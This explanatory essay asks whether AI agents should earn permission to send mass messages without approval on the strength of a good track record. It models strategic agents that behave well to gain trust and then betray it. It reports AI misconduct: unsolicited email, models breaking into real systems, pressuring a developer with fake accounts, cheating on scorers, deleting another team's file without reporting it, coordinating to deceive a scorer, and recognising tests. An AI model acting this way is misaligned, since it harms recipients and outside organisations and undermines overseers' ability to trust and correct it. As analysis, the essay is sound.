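# Mass communication by AI agents: should a good track record ever unlock it?

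## Mass communication, track records and permissions that stay locked

Mass communication by AI agents means software sending messages to large audiences with little or no step-by-step direction. Utilities, manufacturers and public authorities already use ordinary computer systems to send notices of power cuts, recalls of faulty heaters and flood warnings. An agent can take over more of the work, from writing the message to choosing who receives it. The policy question is whether a person must approve each message before it goes out, and whether that requirement should ever lapse because the agent has behaved well for a long time. This is harder to decide for mass messages than for most office tasks because nobody can call a message back once people have read it, and because an agent might behave well just to gain permission to send messages without approval.

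### Agents and permissions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, which are software it can use, such as an email account, a text-message service or a customer database. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including plans and commands for other software. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools let it do) from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself how to reach a goal). An agent that can only look up addresses has a small action-space even if nobody watches it, while one with a web browser can do nearly anything a person at a keyboard can.

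On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent emailed the programmer Rob Pike six paragraphs of thanks that no person had reviewed. The agent was part of AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, where several agents had email accounts and had been told to do random acts of kindness. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the steps from a log. The agent found Pike's address in a public record of code changes, wrote and sent the message in Gmail, and checked that the sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. This took about six minutes.

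A permission is a rule about which actions an agent may take and under what conditions. After the complaints about the Christmas emails, the project's staff told the agents to stop sending unsolicited mail, but a model can fail to follow an instruction. In the stricter sense, a permission is enforced by the software around the model, which blocks a forbidden action whatever the model produces. IMDA recommends this kind of limit where it is feasible. The limit has to cover every route, though. Willison noted that agents with free use of a computer could have opened a new webmail account elsewhere.

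*Trustworthy agents*, by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes three settings a user can choose for each action: always allow, needs approval, or block. A user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends anyone an invitation. These settings need not depend on the agent's ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every step.

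"Needs approval" can mean human approval, used here to mean that a person accepts a specific message before it goes out, or a standing authorisation, where a person approves a rule in advance and the agent may send whatever fits it. The difference is large for broadcasts, and organisations can easily describe a standing authorisation as human approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email, while its policy requires only that each email with an attachment fall within a standing authorisation. Such authorisations are not improper in themselves. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions have long delegated authority by approving rules instead of single actions, and it proposes the same arrangement for agents, which would act inside the agreed boundary, ask at its edge, and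 beyond it hand the matter to a person or do nothing.

### How an agent earns autonomy

Earned autonomy is the practice of removing approval requirements as an agent builds a track record of reliable behaviour. Many descriptions don't specify how much good behaviour is enough. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives exact rules.

In their scheme autonomy belongs to a single skill, never to the agent as a whole. A skill starts in an observation stage, where the agent produces nothing. It then moves to a sandbox, where a supervisor reviews every draft, and from there to a drafting tier, where a person approves each output before it has any outside effect. In the highest tier the agent acts alone and people step in only for exceptions. Entry to the sandbox needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. Every later promotion depends on the correction rate.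 For a window *W* of consecutive outputs,

$$\rho(W) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x \in W} c(x)$$

where *c(x)* is 1 if a person had to correct output *x* and 0 if not. Promotion requires that the rate in the current window be lower than it was three windows earlier and that it lie at or below a fixed ceiling. Where a validated automatic scorer exists, a set share of the outputs must also pass it. Finally, a person must authorise the promotion, and the system records that decision.

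Suppose a utility reviews drafts in windows of 50 and sets a 5% ceiling on the correction rate. Its staff correct 10 drafts in the first window, then 7, then 4, then 2. The rate has fallen from 20% to 4%, so a manager may now promote the skill unless the scorer flags a problem. If the correction rate later rises past a limit, or the incoming work differs too much from what the agent has handled before, the system demotes the skill immediately, without approval. The agent must then qualify again and obtain a fresh authorisation.

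Taken literally, the rules could never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. Weber and Taneja presumably did not intend this, but it shows that the formula measures improvement under correction, which is slightly different from reliability. They also acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped looking. The rules are so far only a design. The accompanying pilot, which used 40 to 60 prompts in each arm and a second AI model as judge, measured the quality of outputs but not whether promoted skills stayed reliable.

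### The four decisions in a broadcast

An organisation that promotes AI agents skill by skill has to define each skill, and "sending messages" is too broad because it covers two activities that have little in common. A broadcast is one message, sometimes with small variations, sent to many people at the sender's initiative. Reply traffic is many separate answers, each to a person who wrote first.

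Volume does not distinguish reply traffic from a broadcast. A customer-service agent that answers 40,000 questions in a month is handling reply traffic. Each person asked for an answer, a mistake in one answer reaches one person, and the month yields 40,000 observations for the track record. A broadcast to 40,000 homes is a single act with 40,000 copies, and in Weber and Taneja's arithmetic it would most naturally count as one output. Some cases fit neither description. The letter to Pike was unrequested, but the agent wrote it for one reader. An agent can write hundreds of such letters, each worded differently, and people could argue over whether the variations are still small.

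A broadcast also involves several decisions, which different people or systems can make. Suppose a water company's laboratory finds bacteria in a sample from a reservoir that feeds 40,000 homes. The company has to tell those households to boil their water.

| Decision | What it settles in the example | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Whether to boil the water or avoid it altogether, for how long, and where to ask questions | A health official who fixed the wording years ago; the duty manager; an agent working from the laboratory report |
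| Recipients | Which homes the reservoir feeds | An engineer with a map of the pipes; whoever maintains a fixed list; an agent searching the customer database |
| Moment | At once, in the morning, or after a second test | The control-room manager; a rule tied to the test result; an agent |
| Release | Whether the finished message now goes out | The duty manager; software acting under a standing authorisation; an agent |

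The company could let an agent write the notice and choose which homes receive it, while the duty manager decides whether to send it. Or it could fix the wording and the list of homes in advance and let the agent send the notice as soon as a test fails. People might describe both arrangements as "the AI sends the warnings", but the agent has the final say only in the second, where it has almost none of the wide discretion it has in the first.

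Approving a notice's release and choosing when to send it can be separate decisions. A manager might approve a notice at midnight for delivery at six, and by six a second test may have shown that the water is clean. Someone then has to decide, or a rule has to specify, whether the earlier approval still holds.

Release is the only one of the four steps that the company cannot undo. Before it, anyone can easily correct the wording, the list or the time. Afterwards, the company can only send a second message and hope that the same people read it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), classes drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outside party as irreversible, alongside executing a financial trade and deleting a database. IMDA likewise lists sending communications among the irreversible actions for which an organisation should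 consider requiring a person's approval.

### What it means to lock a permission

A locked permission is one that an agent cannot earn through any amount of good past behaviour. Here, it is the permission to send a broadcast when no person has approved that particular message. The agent may still draft the notice and assemble the list, and the message goes out once a person approves it.

The lock excludes only one kind of evidence, a record of good behaviour. Ten years of faultless notices would not open it, but a reliable way to inspect an agent's aims might, because that would provide evidence of what the agent is trying to do without relying on its behaviour. The main reason for this distinction is that an agent may behave well strategically, to win trust, while intending to act otherwise when that benefits it. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present agents arguably have no such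 hidden agenda, but they cite controlled experiments in which models behaved differently when under evaluation. Bad behaviour still counts against an agent, and a company may respond by taking away its permission to draft as well.

A permission can stay locked even when an agent has a standing authorisation, as long as the authorisation doesn't rest on the agent's track record. For example, the water company might let an agent release boil-water notices because the wording and the list are fixed and leave little room for error. If it did so because the last fifty notices were fine, it would have unlocked the permission.

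Fixed approval requirements are already common in agent software. According to Anthropic's documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, a call to a connected tool that an organisation has set to "ask" still goes to an approval step when the user has switched on the mode that otherwise bypasses permission checks. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent for scientific computing that always requires confirmation before submitting a workflow, even after the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. These requirements prevent users from skipping approval, but whoever configures the system can still remove them for any reason, including a good track record.

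IMDA's guidance describes a case closer to the definition. Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves password resets without an engineer. It does not handle production deployments or security changes, which make up about a tenth of all requests. Dayos says it will reconsider some of these once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have improved and been shown to work in real use. It is waiting for evidence about the safeguards more than about the agent's conduct, though trials in real use would presumably provide some of both.

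### Three positions

People disagree about whether AI agents should ever earn permission to send mass communications through a good track record, and much of the disagreement is about what a permission should depend on.

One position is that human approval may be relaxed for any action as agents prove reliable. Researchers, AI developers and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 endorsed this in the last of their ten principles for managing agents. They argue that people cannot approve every action in the long chains agents now carry out, so human decisions should come at points chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also say developers should use performance data to judge when a requirement can be loosened. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar "graduated authority", in which agents with a poor reputation work under caps and mandatory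 oversight, and those with a good one work with little intervention. For high-stakes domains they would still require a person's approval where appropriate. On this view, permission to release a broadcast would be among the last an agent earned, because a broadcast is irreversible, but an agent could in principle earn it. The Singapore principles deal with agents that malfunction or that someone misuses or compromises. They don't address agents that pursue misaligned goals while working exactly as built, for which a track record is weakest as evidence.

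A different position is that an agent's permitted level should never exceed the accountability its organisation is prepared to accept. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil that rates what an agent can do on one five-step scale and what it may do on another. At the third permitted level, a person approves the agent's actions, the actions are reversible, or a safeguard limits the damage. At the fourth, people set goals and limits beforehand but don't approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. ExxonMobil holds two of its own agents one level below their ability. One repairs gaps in drilling data and could work unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt other systems, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other advises oil-field engineers and takes no action itself.

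In this framework, an organisation may move an agent up a level as its confidence grows and its means of reversing mistakes improve, so a good record can help, but no record obliges the organisation to do so. The water company could accept responsibility for unsupervised notices tomorrow or refuse it forever, and either choice would be consistent with the framework. One difficulty with broadcasts is that the company accepts the risk while 40,000 households bear a good part of it, and the framework gives them no say in the level.

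A third position is that contacting strangers at scale must stay a human decision. Willison holds this even for a single unsolicited email, because it takes up a stranger's time, and Willison (2026) asks those who run such experiments to keep a person in the loop for outbound actions that affect others. If the objection rests on what a sender owes the recipient, an agent's error rate is irrelevant, and the permission would stay locked even for an agent whose aims everyone could inspect and approve of. It is less clear who counts as a stranger and what a person must decide. A water company's customers are not quite strangers to it, and most of them would want the warning. The term "a human decision" also doesn't specify which of the four decisions a person has to make. The official who wrote the boil-water text years ago and the manager who agreed that a failed test should trigger it both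 made decisions, but neither decided to send this message to these homes tonight.

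## What good past behaviour can show about the next broadcast

Anyone who would relax approval for reliable agents is inferring that an agent that has sent *n* messages without trouble will probably send the next one without trouble. The strength of that inference depends on why the agent might fail. If it fails only by mistake, each clean message adds a little evidence, and we can calculate how much. But if the agent may be behaving well to win trust, even a thousand clean messages can give no evidence about the next one.

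### An agent that only makes honest mistakes

Suppose an agent has a fixed chance *p* of botching any message, and that the outcome of one message has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* clean messages in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a long clean run unlikely, so a long clean run is evidence against a high *p*. The usual convention is to discard every value of *p* under which the run had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound:

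$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is −ln(0.05), which is 2.996, rounded up. After 3,000 clean messages, the bound is 0.1%. After a year of clean daily broadcasts, it has only fallen to 0.8%.

This is a pessimistic figure, not a best guess. Someone who started by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the 366th broadcast at 1 in 367, or about 0.27%. But the pessimistic figure matters more when nobody can undo a failure. At a failure rate of 3/*n*, an agent averages three failures in *n* messages. So a clean year of daily broadcasts is compatible with an agent that would send about three bad ones next year, each to the whole list.

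Emergency notices are much rarer than that. For the water company whose last fifty boil-water notices were fine, the bound is 5.8%. At five notices a year, the company took ten years to build that record, and its bound after the first year was 45%. (The shortcut 3/*n* is unreliable for such small numbers and would give 60%.) Reaching a bound of 0.1% would take six centuries at this rate, or more than eight years at one broadcast a day.

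No company will run the same agent for eight years, because developers replace their models every few months. Strictly speaking, a track record applies only to the model that produced it, though some of the evidence may carry over to later models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own assessment of the dangers its models pose, cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. However, one limitation of that assessment is that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

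A message also counts as clean only because nobody noticed anything wrong with it. If people notice a share *d* of the failures, the bound rises to about 3/(*dn*), so a daily broadcaster whose staff catch half of its errors has a bound of 1.6% after a clean year. The Frontier AI Trends Report from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its rates of cheating in evaluations as lower bounds for a similar reason, since the AI monitor that checks records of what the models did can miss cases. Some broadcast failures are especially hard to notice. A household that the agent left off the list for a boil-water notice doesn't know there was a notice to receive, whereas one that gets the notice by mistake may ring up to ask about it.

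Weber and Taneja propose promotion rules that depend on how often a reviewer corrects the agent. They also recommend periodic seeded checks, which would mean slipping known errors in among the drafts. The share of these errors that the reviewer catches would give the company an estimate of *d*.

### Clean small sends are weak evidence about large ones

The calculation so far assumes the same *p* for every message. Suppose an agent has 3,000 clean sends, of which 2,990 went to fewer than a hundred people and ten went to more than ten thousand. Pooled, they give a bound of 0.1%. If large sends can fail in ways that small ones can't, only the ten large sends are relevant, and they give a bound of 26%.

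Large sends can fail in ways that small ones don't, but only in some parts of the work. An agent that has answered 40,000 customers has given plenty of evidence about whether its messages get facts right, keep a suitable tone and include working links. Those replies are no evidence about how it chooses recipients, because the customers wrote in first. A message to ten named colleagues doesn't test that either, since it doesn't need a database query to find, say, the homes fed by one reservoir. Past messages are evidence about the agent's timing only if the right time to send was in doubt, for example because a second laboratory test was still running.

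Most of the useful evidence on whether an agent can be trusted to release a broadcast comes from days when it sent nothing. An agent that reads laboratory results every day for a year without raising a false alarm has 365 clean observations. With that record, its daily chance of a false alarm could still be as high as 0.8%, or about three false alarms a year. A manager is more likely to remember the five correct notices it sent that year, but those are a much smaller sample and test a different skill. Messaging services that raise sending limits for well-behaved accounts assume that each increase is small enough for the old record to apply.

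A change in an agent's surroundings can also make its record a poor guide, even if the agent isn't scheming. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments in which 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of the time when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The effect persisted on a new problem with no teammates' work in view, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

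Passing a check dishonestly is very different from sending a false flood warning. But a company that lets an agent broadcast may well have it work with other agents, with one drafting the text and another assembling the recipient list. A record the agent earned working alone would be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group.

How much a record seems to prove also depends on which occasions are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and other tests, and found no further case as serious. Four cases in 481 million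 transcripts is about one in 120 million. But Anthropic examined more closely only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed enough signs of internet access, and all four cases came from tests built by the same partner.

The rate was much higher in a setting where the model had a real opportunity to cause an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking challenge in which the British institute had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The comparison is imprecise because the two counts define an incident differently and the larger search doesn't cover the institute's runs. Still, much of the gap arises because the larger search includes many runs that offered little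 opportunity for an incident. An agent's 3,000 clean sends may likewise include only a handful that could have gone badly wrong.

### An agent that behaves well to win trust

The economist Joel Sobel modelled this problem in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), where a receiver must repeatedly decide whether to believe a sender whose motives are uncertain. The sender is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. In each round the sender learns something the receiver needs to know and reports it, truthfully or not. The receiver acts on the report and then finds out whether it was true. The stakes vary from round to round.

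The sender can show reliability only through its actions, so an enemy has to earn belief the same way a friend does. The enemy tells the truth while little is at stake, because although it dislikes helping the receiver, doing so builds its reputation. When the stakes are high enough, it lies, which Sobel describes as cashing in on a reputation, and the receiver ignores it from then on.

A simplified version yields a condition for when betrayal pays. Let *v* be what a strategic agent gets from each period in which people trust it. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values a benefit that comes one period later, relative to the same benefit now. If it betrays, it gains an extra *G* once and loses all trust from the next period on. The trust it would lose is worth δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* and so on, which adds up to δ*v*/(1 − δ). The agent therefore behaves as long as

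$$G < \frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}$$

With δ = 0.99 the right-hand side is 99*v*, so the agent betrays only for a gain worth more than 99 ordinary periods. With δ = 0.9 it is 9*v*. If people would detect the betrayal only with probability *q*, the right-hand side is multiplied by *q*, so a smaller gain is enough for the agent to betray.

This condition does not depend on the length of the record. Suppose misusing a small message would gain the agent 2*v* and misusing a broadcast would gain it 200*v*. At δ = 0.99, the agent will send a thousand small messages without misusing any, then misuse its first broadcast. The thousand messages showed only that the gain from misusing each of them was below 99*v*.

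The prospect of promotion makes the record even less informative. Suppose an agent places no value on ordinary work, so *v* is zero. Misusing a small send would gain it 1 and misusing a broadcast would gain it 1,000, but it can broadcast only after fifty clean sends. At δ = 0.99, the future gain from misusing a broadcast is worth about 605 to the agent on the first day, so it behaves well on all fifty sends. If the company had ruled out promotion, the agent would have had no reason to wait and would have misused the first small send, where it could do little damage.

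*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) found something similar with the roles reversed. In its model, an adviser with known aims reports to a decision-maker who may be secretly biased. A biased decision-maker poses as unbiased while larger stakes lie ahead. When the potential conflict between them is large, the best arrangement starts with small stakes and increases them. A larger potential conflict calls for a smaller start and faster growth afterwards.

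This partly supports earned autonomy. Both parties gain from the honest dealings, and the adviser does better than if the biased party had revealed itself at the start. But the model assumes that people can divide the total stakes as finely as they like over many periods, which a water company can't do with an urgent notice to 40,000 homes. Even in the model, nothing restrains the biased party in the last period.

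A locked permission caps *G*. If an agent always needs approval to send anything to more than a hundred people, the most it can gain from a betrayal that needs no approval is whatever it can get out of a hundred people. If that gain is smaller than the value of continued trust, a strategic agent keeps behaving well indefinitely, and the company gets honest work from it without ever learning its motives. If the gain is larger, the agent misbehaves early, while it can reach only a hundred people.

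The cap has gaps, because an agent might still get a harmful broadcast past the person who approves it. The lock also has to be credible. If an agent has grounds to expect that managers will relent after enough good years, it can again factor in the large prize when deciding how to behave. A company therefore has reason not to promise, even informally, to review the lock in light of good behaviour.

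It is uncertain how well any of this applies to an AI agent. Nobody knows what a strategic AI would value about continued trust or how heavily it would discount the future. If it expected a newer model to replace it in three months, it would have little future to protect and might show less restraint as the date approached, unless its aims extended beyond its replacement. Thousands of organisations may also run copies of one model. If one copy were caught betraying trust, people could stop trusting all of them, which favours restraint. But copies with the same aims might also find betrayal worthwhile at the same time.

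### A worked example with a 5% suspicion

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent is strategic and a 95% chance that it is honest. The 5% is only for illustration. The agent then completes 1,000 small tasks without a fault. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability as

$$P(\text{strategic} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.05\,L_S}{0.05\,L_S + 0.95\,L_H}$$

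where *L*ₛ is the chance that a strategic agent would produce this clean record and *L*ₕ is the chance that an honest one would. The answer depends entirely on how the two kinds of agent behave on small tasks.

| Behaviour on small tasks | *L*ₛ | *L*ₕ | Probability of a strategic agent after 1,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind ever slips | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Strategic agents slip once in 1,000 tasks, honest ones never | 36.8% | 100% | 1.9% |
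| Strategic agents slip once in 1,000 tasks, honest ones once in 500 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 12.5% |

If strategic and honest agents behave alike, the manager learns nothing from the record, and a million clean tasks are no better than a thousand. If strategic agents sometimes slip and honest ones never do, the record helps, and about 4,000 clean tasks would bring the suspicion below 0.1%. As the last row shows, a flawless record could also make a manager slightly more suspicious, because a strategic agent has more reason to be careful than an honest one. Few managers would act on that, and they probably shouldn't, since nobody knows the slip rates.

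Bad behaviour is much more informative than good behaviour. If honest agents never cheat deliberately, one deliberate cheat on a trivial task is enough to show that an agent isn't honest. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a warning that cheating when little is at stake is a bad sign for settings where more is. Good behaviour on low-stakes tasks doesn't similarly show that an agent will behave well when the stakes are higher.

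Suppose a strategic agent would certainly betray the first time it could broadcast without approval. A manager who still sees a 5% chance that the agent is strategic then faces a 5% chance of disaster from betrayal alone. After 3,000 clean messages, the chance of an honest mistake in the next broadcast is at most about 0.1%. Even if the manager's estimate that the agent is strategic had fallen to 1.9%, the risk of betrayal would be nineteen times that figure.

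### Evidence from current models

The table row closest to reality depends partly on whether models can recognise tests. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who set out the research priorities from the Singapore meeting, list this ability among behaviours that now pose a major challenge to safety testing in practice. They want evaluations that still work when a model recognises the test and may understate its dangerous abilities or conceal misalignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

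In the British hacking tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models did so because of better training or because they realised they were being evaluated.

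The cleaner results are evidence about how the newer models will behave elsewhere if training explains them. But if the models did better because they recognised the test, the results could be what both honest and strategic models produce under observation, as in the first row of the table. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily plotting anything, just as drivers who slow down when they see a police car aren't. But an agent is also openly under observation when every draft it writes goes to a reviewer.

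METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined how far a developer can rule out hidden misalignment. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim is right, but mainly because the models' abilities are limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

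The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although METR made no redactions and kept its conclusions. The review's main reason for reassurance doesn't support the case for earned autonomy. If a model behaves safely because it could not gain much by behaving unsafely, *G* is small for now and will grow as models become more capable. A record from the earlier period would then be evidence of how the agent behaved when it had less to gain.

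Gray Swan, a security company, now publishes figures for ordinary misconduct too. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on everyday tasks by averaging the share of runs with a cheat over 25 scenarios. The company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

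OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company choosing an agent should take these large differences seriously.

The low scores are less precise than they look. The design implies at least 125 runs per model, and even a model with no cheats in 125 independent runs would have an upper bound of 2.4% on its cheating rate. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Rates also change a lot between versions, so a record may not carry over to a new model. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A good result on one test also doesn't predict a good result on another. Google's newest models cheated more than the leaders but were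 among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

Prompt injection also makes the betrayal condition matter even when the agent itself isn't strategic. An attacker who can hijack an agent has little reason to do it while the agent can email only ten people. The attacker can wait until the agent has permission to reach 40,000, and by then the company has a long record of honest behaviour from a period when nobody was attacking the agent.

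### Reasons to trust the record anyway

One reply is that people get authority on the same kind of evidence. A duty manager who is authorised to send a boil-water notice probably got the job through years of good work, and an employer can't see into a manager's mind either. Sobel's theory is itself about people, and it explains how reliable behaviour can sustain long-term arrangements that no contract enforces.

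That is true, and the arithmetic in the table applies to managers as well. But employers know more about a manager than the record. A manager could lose a career or go to prison, and employers have a fair idea of what people usually want. In the terms of the betrayal condition, they know that *v* is substantial and that few gains from a false notice would exceed it. With an AI agent, they would be guessing at both *v* and the gains. Organisations don't rely on records alone for people, either. A bank may require a second signature on a large transfer from a clerk with thirty years of spotless service, and nobody takes this as an accusation.

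Another reply is that records do screen for competence, and that incompetence causes most of the trouble. This seems right but incomplete. An agent that sends the wrong link once in fifty messages will almost certainly reveal this within a few hundred. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, with 43% classed as overeagerness, 2% as unauthorised communication and 0.4% as hidden backdoors. The complaints are unverified, and the AI classifier that sorted them put another 43% under "other misalignment", which could be anything. They are also weak evidence against strategic behaviour, since people can report only the misbehaviour they notice.

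The more serious reply is that present agents may not be strategic. Gray Swan's figures give this some support. An agent trying to build a reputation would be unlikely to cheat in half of its test runs, as Grok 4.7 did, and Mythos 5 did nothing to protect its reputation in front of British government evaluators. Most of this looks like models pursuing the immediate goal by any available means. There is some evidence that agents can work together to deceive. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a hacking benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. But they were pursuing a score, which is a much more immediate reward than a permission they might receive next year.

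This argument is strongest for the models that behave worst. When a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, its good score doesn't show whether it is honest or carefully strategic, because either kind of agent would score well. A company would presumably choose its broadcasting agent from the best scorers, and the test is least able to distinguish the two kinds in that group.

How far the reply succeeds depends on how likely one thinks it is that the agent is strategic. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 can mostly ignore it, because honest mistakes are the larger risk even after 3,000 clean messages. The obstacle to unlocking broadcasts is then that 3/*n* shrinks slowly as clean messages accumulate, which a company that sends thousands of similar notices a year could overcome. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100 can't lower it by counting clean messages if a strategic agent would send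 equally clean ones. Lowering that estimate to 1 in 10,000 would take evidence from something other than the agent's behaviour.

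## How the harm from a message grows with its audience

The risk of a broadcast is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the harm that would result. A track record is evidence only about the chance. The harm depends on what the message leads people to do and on how many people receive it, and some kinds of harm grow much faster than the audience.

### The same error in every copy

Take an agent that gets one message in a thousand wrong. If it answers 40,000 customers in a month, about 40 of them receive a wrong answer, and the number rarely falls outside the range from 27 to 53. If it sends one broadcast to 40,000 homes, then 999 times out of 1,000 every home gets a correct notice, and the other time every home gets a wrong one. The average is 40 wrong copies either way, but the spread is very different. For *N* copies and an error rate *p*, the standard deviations are

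$$\sigma_{\text{replies}} = \sqrt{Np(1-p)} \approx 6.3 \qquad\qquad \sigma_{\text{broadcast}} = N\sqrt{p(1-p)} \approx 1{,}264$$

The second is larger by a factor of √*N*, here 200. A company that cared only about the average would have no reason to treat the two activities differently. But its staff can correct 40 wrong answers one at a time over a month, and they can't phone 40,000 homes before breakfast.

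### Which harms grow faster than the audience

Suppose the water company sends a boil-water notice by mistake. 90% of homes read and believe it, and 70% of those later read the correction. One reader in 1,000 works out that the notice is wrong and reports it. Of all the homes on the list, 5% ring the company at once, and staff answer 600 calls an hour. One home in ten ignores the next notice, which is genuine. These percentages are invented to show how the results grow with the number of homes.

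| Result | 400 homes | 4,000 homes | 40,000 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes that believe the notice | 360 | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| Homes that miss the correction and still believe it | 108 | 1,080 | 10,800 |
| Homes that ignore the next, genuine notice | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Total time callers spend waiting | 20 minutes | 33 hours | 3,333 hours |
| Chance that at least one reader reports the mistake | 30% | 97% | almost 100% |

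The first three rows grow in proportion to the audience. Total waiting time grows with the square of the audience, because each caller also delays everyone further back in the queue. With *n* callers and *c* answers an hour, the average wait is about *n*/2*c* hours, so the total is *n*²/2*c*. The same thing happens whenever recipients compete for something limited, such as bottled water. An evacuation alert sent to far too many people, as one was in Los Angeles in 2025, can make them compete for the roads out of town. Some of the harm falls on people who never received the message, such as a customer who can't get through to report a burst main.

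The last row grows more slowly than the audience, and it helps the company. Nobody may ever report a mistaken notice sent to ten homes, but one sent to 40,000 will bring in dozens of reports, probably within minutes. The company can then start correcting the error sooner, which partly offsets the size of the audience. But this helps only with errors that readers can recognise. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

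The company can't call back an email whether it went to one person or 40,000, but a larger audience makes it more likely that somebody acts before the correction arrives. If one recipient in a thousand acts within ten minutes, about 40 out of 40,000 will have acted by then, while a single recipient almost certainly won't have. People react much faster to a message as frightening as Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018.

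Corrections work on the people who receive them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, participants believed it more, and later corrections reversed the effect. But the sender of a broadcast, unlike an experimenter, can't make sure a correction reaches the same people.

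Forwarding increases the harm. If a notice is sent to *N* people, and each person who sees it passes it on to *R* new people on average, it eventually reaches *N*/(1 − *R*) people, provided *R* is below 1. With *R* at 0.5, a notice sent to 40,000 people reaches 80,000. The correction is less interesting, so people forward it less, and with *R* at 0.1 it reaches about 44,000. In both cases the reach is proportional to *N*, but if *R* is 1 or more, the size of the original list hardly matters.

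Trust is the hardest of these to quantify. The table counts only the next notice from the same company, but a household that stops believing text alerts may also ignore a flood warning from a different authority the following winter. The loss is therefore multiplied by the number of genuine messages that all senders will later send through the channel.

### How a refusal became an endorsement

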